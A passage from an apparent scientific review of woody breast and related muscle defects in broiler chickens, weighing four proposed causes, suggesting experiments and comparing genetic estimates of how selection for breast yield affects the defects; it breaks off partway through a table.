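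Damage is also worse near the skin than deep inside the muscle. A photograph in Sihvo's thesis shows a cross-section of a muscle from a 35-day-old bird, with a pale, hard outer layer around a core of normal colour and softness. Pressure from a tight sheath might explain this, since the outer fibres lie directly against it, but so might regional differences in blood supply.

Because the damage is uneven, a tissue sample from deep in the muscle could make a badly affected bird look almost healthy. Feeling a fillet also underestimates how far the disease has spread. Sihvo and colleagues sampled the normal-feeling parts of 15 partly woody muscles, and 14 of the samples had mild or moderate fibre damage.

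### Why males and females differ

Males have more woody breast than females, perhaps mostly because they are heavier, and females have more spaghetti meat. The difference in woody breast doesn't appear in every experiment. When researchers compared the sexes in three modern strains and one old one between two and eight weeks of age, they found no significant difference in the severity of damage seen under the microscope.

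Size may not fully explain why males and females differ in susceptibility. Work by Brothers and colleagues in the collection *Avian Muscle Growth Mechanisms* (2021) links the difference partly to gene activity, which differs between male and female breast muscle.

Spaghetti meat is more common in females even though they are lighter, so size can't explain this pattern either. Differences in connective tissue might explain it. Woody breast has too much connective tissue, whereas in spaghetti meat the fibre bundles separate as if there were too little holding them together. If males tend to repair damaged muscle with more collagen than females do, similar damage could leave a male's fillet hard and a female's loose. This is a guess, which could be tested by comparing collagen in damaged muscles from males and females of the same weight.

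### One disease or two?

White striping and woody breast look and feel different, but they are hard to tell apart under the microscope. *Refining the Diagnosis of Growth-Related Muscle Abnormalities in Chickens* (Praud, Pampouille and colleagues, 2021) lists dying fibres, regrowing fibres, immune cells, fat and scar tissue as features of both. Woody breast muscle has more of each of these than muscle with white striping.

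Praud and colleagues argue that both defects resemble muscular dystrophies, a group of inherited human diseases in which muscle gradually weakens and wastes. The pattern of damage is similar, but the comparison is less useful for explaining what causes the defects. Human dystrophies result from faults in known genes for muscle proteins, while Praud and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic causes of the chicken defects are still unclear.

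The two defects also tend to occur in the same birds. Sihvo recorded both for 224 birds of the first flock:

| | No white stripes | White stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Not woody | 79 | 53 |
| Woody | 6 | 86 |

Both defects occurred in 86 birds, compared with about 57 expected by chance if the defects were unrelated. Of the woody birds, 93% had stripes, whereas only 62% of the striped birds were woody. We would expect this if striping were an early or mild form of the disease and woody breast a later or more severe one. Birds with stripes alone also had little or no fibre damage, which fits this explanation.

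*Onset of white striping and progression into wooden breast* goes further and treats striping as the first of four stages that lead to woody breast. However, every muscle the researchers photographed from day 16 onwards had stripes, including all those at the final stage, so any later defect would have seemed to follow from striping. The six Finnish birds with woody breast and no stripes also count against this sequence, unless their stripes were too faint to see.

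The location of the stripes is also hard to reconcile with the view that woody breast and white striping are one disease. If stripes and hardness were signs of the same damage at the same stage, they should appear in the same places, but in birds with only one hard patch, the stripes usually ran through the whole muscle. A defender of the one-disease view could reply that the soft parts of these muscles were mostly damaged too, only less severely.

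Genetic evidence, like the microscopic evidence, links woody breast and white striping. *Identification of circulating metabolites associated with wooden breast and white striping* cites a genetic correlation of 0.9 between the defects. This is strong evidence of a shared cause, but it doesn't prove that they are one disease, because the correlation could also be high if genes for a large breast made birds more prone to two separate diseases.

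Even with a correlation of 0.9, some birds can inherit more of one tendency than the other. Avci-Kupeli, Caglar-Kupeli and Petek (2025), in *Histopathologic evaluation of wooden breast and white striping myopathy*, found that a broiler genotype called Anadolu-T had less severe woody breast but more severe white striping than the birds they compared it with. Only the difference in woody breast was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that birds with less of one defect can have more of the other.

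White striping and woody breast are probably two signs of one process of muscle damage and repair. Stripes can appear when the damage is slight, and hardness usually appears when the damage is more extensive. It is less certain that an individual bird develops striping before woody breast.

Processors still have reason to name woody breast and white striping separately, because the two affect meat quality differently. In *Textural and physical properties of breast fillets with myopathies*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2022) tested 300 fillets with different combinations of woody breast, white striping and spaghetti meat. They found that white striping harmed meat quality least and spaghetti meat harmed it most.

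## What starts the damage?

By the time a fillet feels woody, the muscle contains dying fibres, inflamed veins, fat and scar tissue, and it is hard to tell which came first. Researchers have proposed four main explanations:

- The fibres outgrow their blood supply, so oxygen runs short and waste builds up.
- Satellite cells, the stem cells that help muscle fibres grow and heal, are too few or too worn out, so damage ends in scar tissue and fat.
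- The muscle takes in more fat and sugar than it can handle, as in diabetes.
- Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy, fail and produce chemicals that damage the fibre.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing damaged muscle with healthy muscle, so it only weakly supports any of the proposed causes. Finding a change before the damage appears is stronger evidence, and altering a suspected cause and then checking for the disease is better still.

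### Why gene activity rarely separates cause from consequence

*Characterization of a novel chicken muscle disorder through differential gene expression* compared gene activity in breast muscle from five affected and six unaffected males, all 47 days old. It used RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies that cells make of each gene they use. More than 1,600 genes differed in activity between the two groups. The researchers interpreted the pattern as evidence of hypoxia (too little oxygen), oxidative stress (damage by reactive forms of oxygen) and excess calcium inside the fibres.

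Fibre damage probably begins at about two weeks of age, so some of these birds could have been ill for a month. Over that time, inflammation, repair and scarring each change the activity of many genes. The gene or genes that started the disease may be on the list, but the list does not distinguish them from genes whose activity changed later.

Changes in the mix of cells also distort the RNA counts. Suppose immune cells supply 2% of the RNA in healthy muscle and 10% in woody muscle. A gene that only immune cells use will then seem five times as active in woody muscle, even if each immune cell uses it no more than in healthy muscle.

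One of the six "unaffected" birds had gene activity like that of the affected ones, and the researchers suspected it was in the early stages of the disease. *RNA-sequencing revisited data shed new light on wooden breast myopathy* (Bordini, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later reanalysed data from six affected and five unaffected birds using a newer version of the chicken genome. These appear to be the same 11 birds, with the suspected early case moved to the affected group. This time the results pointed mainly to mitochondria and energy metabolism, so two of the four explanations may be based partly on the same few birds.

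The results also depend on the birds' age. Hoque and colleagues describe an experiment in which affected birds had low activity in one gene for carbohydrate metabolism at 42 days and high activity in another at 56 days. A researcher who sampled only one of these ages could easily conclude that the disease suppresses or stimulates carbohydrate metabolism, depending on the age chosen.

Newer methods sequence the RNA in individual cell nuclei, which avoids mixing different cells together. *RUNX1‐Mediated Hypoxic Signaling Impairs Myogenesis and Promotes Fibrosis in Myopathies* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 12,000 nuclei from normal and severely woody muscle. But the researchers combined the muscle of eight birds into one sample for each group, so this part of their data cannot show how much birds within a group differed. The birds were also 42 days old, and finding more differences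 doesn't help identify what starts the damage if the muscle was already diseased when sampled. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, a 2026 review, raises the same objection to a study that found 3,444 altered genes and 119 altered metabolites (the small molecules that cells make and use).

### Do the fibres outgrow their blood supply?

A chicken hatches with all the breast muscle fibres it will normally have, so the muscle grows mainly because those fibres get larger. Larger fibres leave less room between them for capillaries, the smallest blood vessels. Alnahhas, Pouliot and Saucier (2023), in *The hypoxia-inducible factor 1 pathway plays a critical role in the development*, review several comparisons between types of broiler. In one, healthy muscle from a fast-growing commercial line had 121% larger fibres and 34% fewer capillaries than muscle from a slow-growing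 line. In another, 3.5 kg broilers had 18% thicker fibres and 23% fewer capillaries than 2.5 kg broilers.

Large fibres are also harder to supply with oxygen. If a fibre uses oxygen at the same rate throughout, doubling its cross-sectional area doubles the drop in oxygen pressure from its surface to its centre.

Cells constantly make a protein called HIF-1α but normally destroy it within minutes, through a reaction that needs oxygen. When oxygen runs short, the protein builds up and switches on hundreds of genes. According to Alnahhas and colleagues, fibres then rely more on releasing energy without oxygen, their mitochondria work less well, and the muscle makes more fat and scar tissue. Releasing energy without oxygen also produces lactic acid, which poor circulation would leave in the muscle. This single chain of events could explain the dying fibres, white stripes and hardness.

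The disease cannot have caused the low capillary counts in healthy muscle, so they are better evidence than most. But those muscles stayed healthy with fewer capillaries, so a sparse blood supply isn't enough by itself to cause woody breast.

Evidence that affected muscle lacks oxygen comes from birds that were already ill. In the 47-day-old males, seven genes that HIF-1 controls had altered activity, but the genes for HIF-1 itself did not. That doesn't rule out hypoxia, because oxygen controls HIF-1α mainly by changing how fast cells break it down. However, at least three of the seven genes also help build or remodel connective tissue, so scarring alone might explain those changes.

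Other researchers measured oxygen more directly. *Quantum Blue Reduces the Severity of Woody Breast Myopathy* (Greene, Flees and colleagues, 2019) reports less oxygen and haemoglobin in the breast muscle and blood of affected birds, measured with reflected light and a portable blood analyser. *Hypoxia-mediated programmed cell death is involved in the formation of wooden breast* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reports fewer capillaries per fibre as well as low blood oxygen. Zhao and colleagues exposed the breast muscle of anaesthetised birds and measured blood flow with a laser. The flow was lower in three birds with woody breast than in three normal ones, but swelling and scarring could have reduced it.

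Crowded capillaries in the breast alone don't easily explain why Zhao and colleagues also found low oxygen in blood from a wing vein. Perhaps the heart and lungs of affected birds cannot keep up with such large bodies, so the blood carries too little oxygen even before it reaches the breast.

Two trials tested the effect of oxygen by keeping broilers in low-pressure chambers that imitate thin mountain air. In one, researchers divided 200 birds into two groups of similar weight at 15 days of age. One group stayed at the local altitude and the other lived at a simulated 1,800 m until six weeks of age. Alnahhas and colleagues reported woody breast in 90% of the birds in the chambers and 28% of the others.

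In *Hypoxia-induced apoptotic pathways and their contribution to fibrosis progression*, Yan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 192 male Ross 308 birds using a simulated altitude of 3,000 m. They also gave half the birds a drug that blocks caspases, the enzymes that carry out programmed cell death. The table shows results at 42 days, with woody breast scored from 0 to 3.

| Group | Median woody breast score | Share of muscle section that was scar tissue |
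|---|---|---|
| Normal air | 0 | under 2% |
| Thin air | 2.5 | 31% |
| Thin air and drug | 1.5 | 20% |

The birds in thin air weighed 2.4 kg, compared with 2.9 kg for those in normal air, and their fibres were about a third smaller in cross-section. Lighter birds usually have less woody breast, so lack of oxygen seems able to damage muscle even when the fibres are not unusually large. The drug reduced the scarring but did not lower HIF-1α, which suggests that some of the scarring depends on cell death that follows hypoxia. However, the researchers did not check how much of the drug reached the pectoralis major.

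This trial's results call for caution. The birds in normal air lived in floor pens, not in chambers at normal pressure, so housing could explain part of the difference. They were also remarkably healthy for 2.9 kg broilers, given how common hard muscle was in the Finnish flocks by that age. Some numbers are also odd, such as the death rate of 3.1% reported for a group of 48 birds, in which one death would be 2.1% and two would be 4.2%.

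The larger problem with both trials is that thin air deprives the whole body of oxygen. The birds that died in Yan and colleagues' chambers had heart failure and fluid in the abdomen. The trials are good evidence that hypoxia can cause or worsen woody breast, but they can't show that the breast muscle of a chicken in an ordinary barn becomes that short of oxygen before any fibres die.

### Do satellite cells fail to repair the muscle?

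Satellite cells normally lie dormant on the surface of muscle fibres. When a fibre is growing or injured, they multiply, then stop dividing, mature, and fuse with the fibre or with one another to form a new fibre. Growth and repair therefore depend on the same cells. If fast growth uses them up, or if they stop halfway through this process, fat and collagen fill the gaps left by dead fibres.

According to *A career reflection* (Velleman, 2025), selection for growth has reduced the ability of satellite cells to multiply and mature in broilers but increased it in meat turkeys. Daughtry, Berio and colleagues proposed in *Satellite cell-mediated breast muscle regeneration decreases with broiler size* (2017) that disruption of these cells partly explains why growing broilers develop muscle diseases. If so, the cells should already be weak in young birds that later develop woody breast. Poor repair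 in birds that already have woody breast is much weaker evidence, because long illness could exhaust the cells.

Most of the direct evidence has this weakness. *Dysfunctional terminal differentiation of satellite cells in the wooden breast muscle* (2025) compared normal and woody muscle from Ross 308 birds at 42 days and found that the satellite cells in woody muscle failed at the last stage of maturing. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the nuclei they studied, where more of the satellite cells in woody muscle had become active but fewer had begun to mature into muscle.

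Researchers disagree about whether affected muscle has too few satellite cells. A protein called Pax7 marks these cells, and in the trial at a simulated altitude of 1,800 m, affected muscle had less of it than unaffected muscle. *Role of muscle satellite cells in the Wooden Breast broiler chicken meat*, a dissertation from Auburn University, found more Pax7 in affected muscle. Both findings could be right if the cells first multiply in response to damage and later run out, but testing this would require samples from several ages.

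There is also evidence against the idea that selection for growth leaves chickens with poor muscle repair. Researchers used barium chloride, which kills muscle fibres, to injure the breast muscle in two lines of chickens, one selected for high body weight and the other for low. The heavy line recovered faster and more completely. These were not modern commercial broilers, and they were healing from a single injury, whereas a woody muscle suffers new damage for weeks. Still, if selection for weight always exhausted satellite cells, we would expect the heavy line to recover less well.

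This explanation has the most trouble accounting for the first injury. Poor repair can turn damage into a scar, but something must damage the fibre first. *Why breast muscle satellite cell heterogeneity is an issue of importance* proposes that selection has made breast fibres three to five times larger in cross-section, and that they press against one another until they are injured. The same crowding leaves less space for capillaries, which makes the first explanation relevant again.

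Satellite cells need a capillary within about 21 micrometres to regenerate muscle. Alnahhas and colleagues report average fibre diameters of 33 micrometres in an unselected Thai breed and 52 in a commercial strain. If each fibre touched only one capillary, about 43% of the Thai fibre's surface would be within 21 micrometres of that capillary, compared with 26% of the commercial fibre's. Real fibres have several capillaries around them, so the true percentages are higher, but the comparison shows how larger fibres could leave more satellite cells too far from a capillary.

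Experiments on isolated cells suggest that hypoxia can cause the repair failure. Jung, Kim and colleagues took satellite cells from five-day-old chicks, which are too young to have most of the damage seen in woody breast. With little oxygen, the cells multiplied more but formed less muscle (*Hypoxia promotes proliferation and inhibits myogenesis in broiler satellite cells*, 2024).

Zhao and colleagues identified a possible mechanism involving RUNX1, a protein that switches other genes on and off. It was more abundant in woody muscle, and 24 hours in 1% oxygen increased it in both satellite cells and fibroblasts, the cells that make collagen. Reducing RUNX1 in satellite cells made them multiply less and fuse into more muscle, while increasing it had the opposite effect. Extra RUNX1 also made fibroblasts produce more collagen, so the protein could both block muscle repair and promote scarring.

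These experiments are real interventions, but they were done on cells in dishes. The control cells are usually kept in ordinary air, which contains about 21% oxygen, far more than reaches cells inside a living muscle. The difference between 21% and 1% oxygen is probably much greater than the difference between healthy and woody breast muscle. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the effect of RUNX1 in live birds.

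### Does the muscle take in too much fat and sugar?

Lake and Abasht (2020), in *Glucolipotoxicity*, argue that woody breast resembles the complications of diabetes. In mammals, a muscle overloaded with fat usually responds less to insulin, the hormone that triggers sugar uptake, and so takes in less sugar. Chicken muscle depends much less on insulin for this, so it may go on absorbing as much sugar as before, or even more, when it fills with fat. Lake and Abasht suggest that this surplus of fat and sugar damages the muscle fibres much as diabetes damages the heart and blood vessels of mammals.

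Some of the earliest evidence points to changes in how the muscle processes fat. In *Increased Expression of Lipid Metabolism Genes in Early Stages of Wooden Breast*, researchers took small samples of breast muscle from 101 living birds at 14 days, then raised the birds to seven weeks to see which developed the disease. Genes involved in processing fat were already more active in the birds that later had woody breast. The researchers took the samples too early for weeks of illness to explain the difference.

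Fourteen days may be too late to see what starts the damage, because some fibres have probably begun to break down by then and the first inflamed veins appear even earlier. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals alterations in perivascular macrophage lipid metabolism* (2024), which mapped where genes were active in the tissue, also found altered fat processing near the vessels at the onset of the disease. The altered cells were macrophages, so some of the early activity in fat-processing genes may come from immune cells responding to damage rather than from muscle fibres with too much fuel.

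Evidence from older birds is weaker. Hoque and colleagues describe a comparison of affected and unaffected birds at 49 days. The affected birds had accumulated about eight times as much triglyceride, the main form of stored fat, in the breast muscle, but less in the liver and the fat pad. An oversupply of fat to the whole body should increase all three. The pattern fits better with a muscle that attracts or makes fat, or with fat filling the space that dead fibres leave.

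In *Identification of circulating metabolites associated with wooden breast and white striping*, researchers measured 581 substances in the blood of 246 male broilers at about seven weeks. After adjusting for body weight, they linked 98 of them to woody breast. The strongest link was with 3-methylhistidine, which muscle releases when its contractile proteins break down. Some fats, called sphingolipids, also differed clearly, but we might expect sugars and fats to have the strongest links if a surplus of fuel were driving the disease. Levels of 3-methylhistidine alone identified affected birds with 82% accuracy, which makes it useful for diagnosis, but they don't explain why the muscle is breaking down.

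Boerboom, Navarro-Villa and van Kempen (2022), in *Metabolomic Analysis of Wooden Breast Myopathy Shows a Disturbed Lipid Metabolism*, studied the muscle of 51 birds at 35 days and found different metabolic patterns in woody and striped muscle. They infer that the two conditions have different causes, which conflicts with Lake and Abasht's single explanation for both. But two stages of one disease could also differ in chemistry, especially if far more fibres have died in one of them.

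Hypoxia could also produce the excess fat. In the trial at a simulated 1,800 m, affected muscle had more of several enzymes that make fatty acids. When the researchers kept satellite cells from normal muscle in low oxygen for just two hours, the genes for these enzymes became more active. Early signs of fat processing therefore fit both explanations, and telling them apart would require measuring oxygen in the same birds.

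Reducing feed would not show whether the damage starts with the muscle's fuel supply or its growth, because it changes both. The muscle gets less fat and sugar, but it also grows more slowly, which leaves more room for capillaries and reduces the demand on satellite cells. A fair test would change how much fat and sugar the breast muscle takes in while keeping its growth the same.

### Do the mitochondria fail first?

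Faulty mitochondria supply less energy and leak more reactive oxygen, which damages membranes and proteins. Damaged membranes let calcium into the muscle fibre. Excess calcium activates enzymes that digest the fibre. It also further harms the mitochondria, so a small fault could become worse.

Greene, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial dysfunction is a hallmark of woody breast myopathy in broiler chickens*, found abnormal mitochondria and extra calcium both in affected muscle and in young muscle cells deprived of oxygen. Because the researchers changed the oxygen supply in the cell experiment, the result shows that hypoxia can cause mitochondrial failure. It is therefore better evidence for hypoxia as the starting point than for mitochondrial failure.

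If mitochondria were weak from the outset, we might expect problems outside the breast. Shakeri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in *Mitochondrial Dysfunction Across Multiple Organs in Broilers Exhibiting Wooden Breast Myopathy*, comparing ten eight-week-old males with severe woody breast to ten with none. They measured two mitochondrial enzymes, citrate synthase and complex II, and ATP, the molecule that carries energy within cells. The table shows how much lower each was in the affected birds.

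| Tissue | Citrate synthase | Complex II | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast muscle | 24% | 58% | 9% |
| Liver | 21% | 39% | 18% |
| Duodenum (first part of the small intestine) | 39% | 49% | no significant difference |
| Pancreas | 18% | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. The researchers made about two dozen comparisons, including tests of the antioxidant glutathione, and 13 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But the affected birds were 10% heavier, and large, fast-growing birds could have different livers and intestines whether or not they have woody breast. Severe muscle disease could also cause changes elsewhere in the body. Shakeri and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say their results can't establish a cause.

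In the breast muscle, complex II activity was less than half the normal level, but ATP was only 9% lower. Breast fibres have few mitochondria and get most of their energy without oxygen, so they may tolerate weak mitochondria fairly well. If failing mitochondria start the disease, they more likely do so through reactive oxygen and calcium than through a lack of energy.

The evidence on oxidative stress is mixed. *Oxidative Stress and Metabolic Perturbations in Wooden Breast Disorder in Chickens* found signs of it in affected muscle. Reactive oxygen uses up glutathione, so glutathione levels should fall. In Yan and colleagues' trial, birds in thin air had about a third as much glutathione in their breast muscle as the controls. But Boerboom and colleagues found more glutathione than normal in woody muscle from ordinary birds. Muscle can make extra antioxidants in response to stress, so a single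 measurement could be high or low depending on the stage of the disease.

Nobody has shown in live broilers that mitochondria fail before the fibres are damaged, so mitochondrial failure is the least supported of the four as a first cause. Rimmer and Zumbaugh (2024) review metabolism in woody breast in *Skeletal muscle metabolic characteristics and fresh meat quality defects* and conclude that it is still unclear whether the metabolic changes help start the disease or only result from it.

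### How the explanations could fit together

The four explanations can all be true, because each problem can lead to the others. Large fibres with few capillaries run short of oxygen. This hypoxia harms mitochondria, increases fat production and stops satellite cells from maturing. Fibres die, and scar tissue replaces them. The swollen, scarred muscle then squeezes its own blood vessels, which makes the hypoxia worse.

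A cycle like this could begin at any point. For example, too much fat could damage the mitochondria first, and the resulting swelling could then cut off the blood supply. The muscle would look much the same by slaughter age wherever the cycle began, which is why so many researchers studying older birds have found support for the explanation they preferred.

Hypoxia is the most likely starting point because the best experiments support it and it can produce the other three problems. The samples from 14-day-old birds make a surplus of fat and sugar the strongest alternative. Satellite cells probably matter more for healing damaged muscle than for starting the damage.

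None of the four explanations fully accounts for why birds in the same flock differ so much. *Physiological and Pathological Mitochondrial Clearance Is Related to Pectoralis Major Muscle Pathogenesis* notes that broilers of the same age and genetics, raised in the same way, can have no woody breast, a mild case or a severe one. A cycle in which damage causes more damage, but only above a certain level, might help explain this. Small differences in breast size or blood supply at two weeks could then become large ones by six weeks. This idea is speculative, but it could be tested along with the four explanations.

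### Experiments that could tell them apart

If each explanation were the true starting point, researchers should find different things in the first two weeks:

| Starting point | Expected before fibres die | What should prevent the disease at normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| Too little oxygen | Low oxygen in the breast muscle, with normal fat and mitochondria | More oxygen or more capillaries |
| Poor repair | Satellite cells that mature badly even with enough oxygen | Healthier satellite cells |
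| Too much fat and sugar | Surplus fuel in the fibres while oxygen is still normal | Less fuel entering the muscle |
| Failing mitochondria | Weak mitochondria while oxygen and fuel are still normal | Protecting the mitochondria |

Researchers could start by following the same birds from hatching. At 5, 8 and 11 days, before most fibre damage begins, they could measure oxygen in the breast with reflected light and take a tiny needle sample from one side of the breast to check fat, mitochondria and satellite cells. They would then raise the birds to six weeks and score the other side, which the needle had not injured. If about half the birds had hard muscle by then, as in the second Finnish flock, 100 birds would yield large groups with and without the disease. Comparing birds of the same weight would show which early difference best predicts it.

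Even a good predictor might not be a cause, because a large breast could lead to both low oxygen and high fat. The researchers would need to change one thing at a time. Adding oxygen would reveal more than the mountain-air trials, which reduced it. One group of chicks would live in chambers with extra oxygen and another in identical chambers with ordinary air, and the researchers would adjust the feed so that both groups grew equally fast.

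If hypoxia starts the disease, birds given extra oxygen should have fewer dying fibres from the beginning. If poor repair is the main problem, about as many fibres should die at first as in untreated birds, but the muscle should heal better, since satellite cells also need oxygen. Extra oxygen should make little difference to a surplus of fat and sugar, and it might make failing mitochondria worse by giving them more oxygen to turn into harmful forms.

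Another approach would be to compare the two breast muscles of the same chicken. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Single‐Nucleus RNA Sequencing Identifies CREM as a Brake on Myofiber Hypertrophy*, examined 91,144 nuclei from chicken breast muscle and identified a protein, CREM, that limits how large fibres grow. If researchers could increase CREM on one side only, the two muscles would have fibres of different sizes but share a heart, lungs, feed and hormones. Less disease on the treated side would suggest that fibre size contributes to the damage, while equal disease on both sides would point to a problem in the whole body, such as the weak mitochondria that Shakeri and colleagues found in several organs.

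Researchers could use the same design to test repair by reducing RUNX1 in one breast muscle before the damage begins and examining both sides at two weeks and again at six. If the treated side had as many dying fibres as the untreated side at two weeks but much less scar tissue at six, failed repair would explain why the damage lasts but not why it starts.

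## Did selection for breast yield cause the defects?

An unusually large breast muscle would probably worsen whichever problem damages the first fibres, and breeders spent decades enlarging that muscle. Many researchers therefore blame selection for yield, or for the fast growth that came with it, and Riber and Wurtz present this as the common belief.

Aviagen's scientists disagree. In *Strategies and opportunities to control breast myopathies*, Bailey (2023) argues that the defects share little genetic background with body weight or breast yield, and that changes on the farm can reduce them more quickly.

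Even so, selection for yield was probably a major cause. Aviagen's estimates describe differences between birds within a single modern line, but the dispute is mainly about how modern birds came to differ from older ones.

### Estimates from families of birds

Researchers estimate heritability by checking how closely relatives resemble each other. If chickens with the same father have more similar scores than unrelated chickens in the same pen, researchers use a statistical model to attribute the extra similarity to genes. They estimate genetic correlations similarly, for example by checking whether siblings of large-breasted birds have more woody breast than average.

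In 2015, Bailey and colleagues published the first such estimates for woody breast and white striping. They used Aviagen's routine records from two purebred lines in southern Scotland, covering six generations and more than 97,000 birds scored for woody breast. Breast meat averaged 29.4% in Line A, which the company had selected for high yield, and 21.7% in Line B, a moderate-yield line. In 2020, Bailey and colleagues did the same with about 38,700 birds from a high-yield line in Tennessee.

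French researchers got very different results. Alnahhas, Berri and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic parameters of white striping in relation to body weight, carcass composition*, scored 1,349 six-week-old broilers from two experimental lines. Both lines came from a commercial fast-growing line, but the public institute INRA had selected them for high or low acidity of the breast meat, not for yield. Lake and colleagues made similar estimates for their commercial crossbreds, Cobb 500 broilers, but measured only body weight and not breast yield.

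| Population | Heritability of woody breast | Heritability of white striping | Genetic correlation of woody breast with yield | Genetic correlation of white striping with yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviagen line A, Scotland | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Aviagen line B, Scotland | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Aviagen line, Tennessee | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| French experimental lines | not studied | 0.65 | not studied | 0.68 |
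| Cobb 500 crossbreds | 0.49 | 0.50 | not measured | not measured |

Bailey and colleagues concluded from the Scottish figures that yield was not the main cause of the defects and that non-genetic factors mattered more. Alnahhas and colleagues called genetics a major determinant of white striping, and warned that breeders who select against it will have to give up some progress in yield.

Aviagen's conclusions also go further than its own figures support. In 2020, Bailey and colleagues wrote that selection for weight and yield had not increased the birds' genetic tendency to develop the defects. But a genetic correlation of 0.41 between yield and woody breast means that selecting for yield alone would increase woody breast. Bailey and colleagues also wrote that selection for yield and weight is not the sole cause, which is fair.

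### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the defects. Two birds can both score 0 for woody breast even if one is much closer to developing it. Geneticists call this unseen tendency liability, and assume that the defect appears only when liability passes a threshold. Alnahhas and colleagues estimated the heritability of liability to white striping, while the other researchers estimated the heritability of the scores. The heritability of scores is usually lower because the grades are few and broad, so birds with different liabilities often get the same one.

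Dempster and Lerner published a formula in 1950 that converts between the two for a defect that is either present or absent:

heritability of scores = heritability of liability × z² / [p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of birds with the defect, and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold. About half of the French birds had stripes, so p is 0.5 and z is 0.399. The multiplier is 0.159/0.25, or 0.64, so a heritability of 0.65 for liability becomes 0.41 for scores. That is a little above the 0.34 in line A and below the 0.50 in the Cobb birds. Much of the apparent disagreement about the heritability of white striping therefore comes from using different scales.

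The same formula makes Aviagen's low figures for woody breast harder to interpret. When a defect is rare, nearly every bird scores 0, so the scores give little information about which families are close to the threshold. Only 3.19% of line A had woody breast, which gives a multiplier of 0.166, so a heritability of 0.097 for the scores would correspond to about 0.58 for liability.

That conversion is rough, because Aviagen used three grades and the formula is for two. For line B, where only 0.16% of birds had woody breast, it gives an impossible heritability above 1, so we can't rely on it for a defect that rare. But it does show that scores can have a low heritability even when genes strongly influence liability.

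Rarity is a weaker explanation for the low figure from Tennessee. The average woody breast score there was 0.19, and every affected bird scored at least 1, so at most 19% of the birds had the defect. If the share was between 10% and 19%, a heritability of 0.07 for the scores converts to about 0.15 to 0.20 for liability. This is still far below the 0.49 that Lake and colleagues found for scores.

Several other differences could have raised their estimate. Their scale was more sensitive to mild cases, and their birds were at least a week older than those in Tennessee, so more of them had time to develop the disease. They also used DNA to work out how closely the birds were related, while Aviagen used pedigrees, which treat all full siblings as equally related even though some pairs share more DNA than others.

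Using DNA raised the estimated heritability of white striping in turkeys by a third, to 0.20, according to *Genetic architecture of white striping in turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo)*. The earlier estimate, based on pedigrees, came from *Genetic Parameters of White Striping and Meat Quality Traits* (Vanderhout, Leishman and colleagues, 2022), which used records on 11,986 male turkeys from three purebred lines.

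Crossbreeding probably matters too, because a commercial flock can have genetic variation that none of its parent lines has. If every bird in one pedigree line carries one version of a gene and every bird in another carries a different version, the gene causes no variation within either line. But when companies cross the two lines and breed from the offspring to produce commercial broilers, some chicks inherit one version and some the other.

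Bailey and colleagues also objected that Alnahhas and colleagues did not separate the effects of genes on white striping from those of conditions inside the egg. Chicks from the same hen share both, so this could have inflated the French heritability estimate, but probably not by much. In the Tennessee line, these maternal effects made up 3.4% of the variation in white striping. Because full siblings share only half of their additive genetic variation, ignoring a maternal effect could add up to twice its size to the heritability, or about 0.07 here. Unless maternal effects were far larger in the French birds, most of the 0.65 would remain. Lake and colleagues did not fit a maternal effect either, so their estimates may also be slightly too high.

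### The disagreement about yield

Differences in scale have little effect on genetic correlations, because the conversion shrinks the numerator and denominator in the same proportion. Something else must therefore explain why the genetic correlation between white striping and yield was 0.03 in line A and 0.68 in the French birds.

Alnahhas and colleagues found that striping was correlated with the amount of breast meat within each of the two French lines (0.74 and 0.62), so the correlation did not come only from combining them. Pooling the lines could have created one even if neither trait affected the other, because the line with less acidic meat had both more breast meat and more striping. Within each line, striping was strongly correlated with the size of the pectoralis major, the muscle that develops stripes, but hardly at all with the size of the smaller muscle underneath (0.06 and 0.02).

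Growth rate may explain more. Line A birds weighed 2.33 kg at 42 days, while the Tennessee birds weighed 3.03 kg at 40 days. Both lines had a breast yield of about 29%, but the genetic correlation between woody breast and yield was close to zero in the lighter birds and 0.41 in the heavier ones. Perhaps a large breast becomes a problem mainly when the bird also grows fast, in which case a study of slower-growing birds would miss the connection.

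Aviagen's estimate of the genetic correlation between the two defects changed in a similar way. In 2015, Bailey and colleagues took correlations of 0.21 in line A and 0.35 in line B as a sign that the conditions were independent. The correlation was 0.74 in the Tennessee birds and 0.88 in the Cobb birds. By 2020, Bailey and colleagues thought a common origin was probable. The early correlations for woody breast are the least informative of Aviagen's figures because they came from lines in which few birds had it.

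The researchers' employers could also have influenced the results. Aviagen sells the birds, and farmers and processors would have reason to complain if its selection had caused the defects. Its data are private, although it says it will grant access by agreement. But Aviagen published the correlation of 0.41, which does not help its case, and its datasets are by far the largest. The company's interest seems more likely to have affected how its scientists interpreted the numbers than the numbers themselves. The French team was not fully independent of the industry either, since it included staff from an association of French poultry breeders.

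### How much selection for yield would increase the defects

We can compare the estimates by calculating what each would mean for a breeder who selects only for yield. The expected change in a defect after one generation, in standard deviations, is:

change = i × h(yield) × h(defect) × genetic correlation

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in yield. An intensity of 1 means breeding from roughly the top 38% of birds. Each h is the square root of a heritability.

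In the formula, multiplying i by h(yield) gives the parents' average genetic advantage in yield. Multiplying that by the genetic correlation gives the part of the advantage that also affects the defect, and multiplying by h(defect) converts that part into a change in the defect. For the Tennessee birds, with heritabilities of 0.40 for yield and 0.25 for white striping, the result is 1 × 0.63 × 0.31 × 0.50, or about 0.10.

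| Population | h(yield) | h(striping) | Genetic correlation | Increase in white striping per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviagen line A, Scotland | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Aviagen line B, Scotland | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
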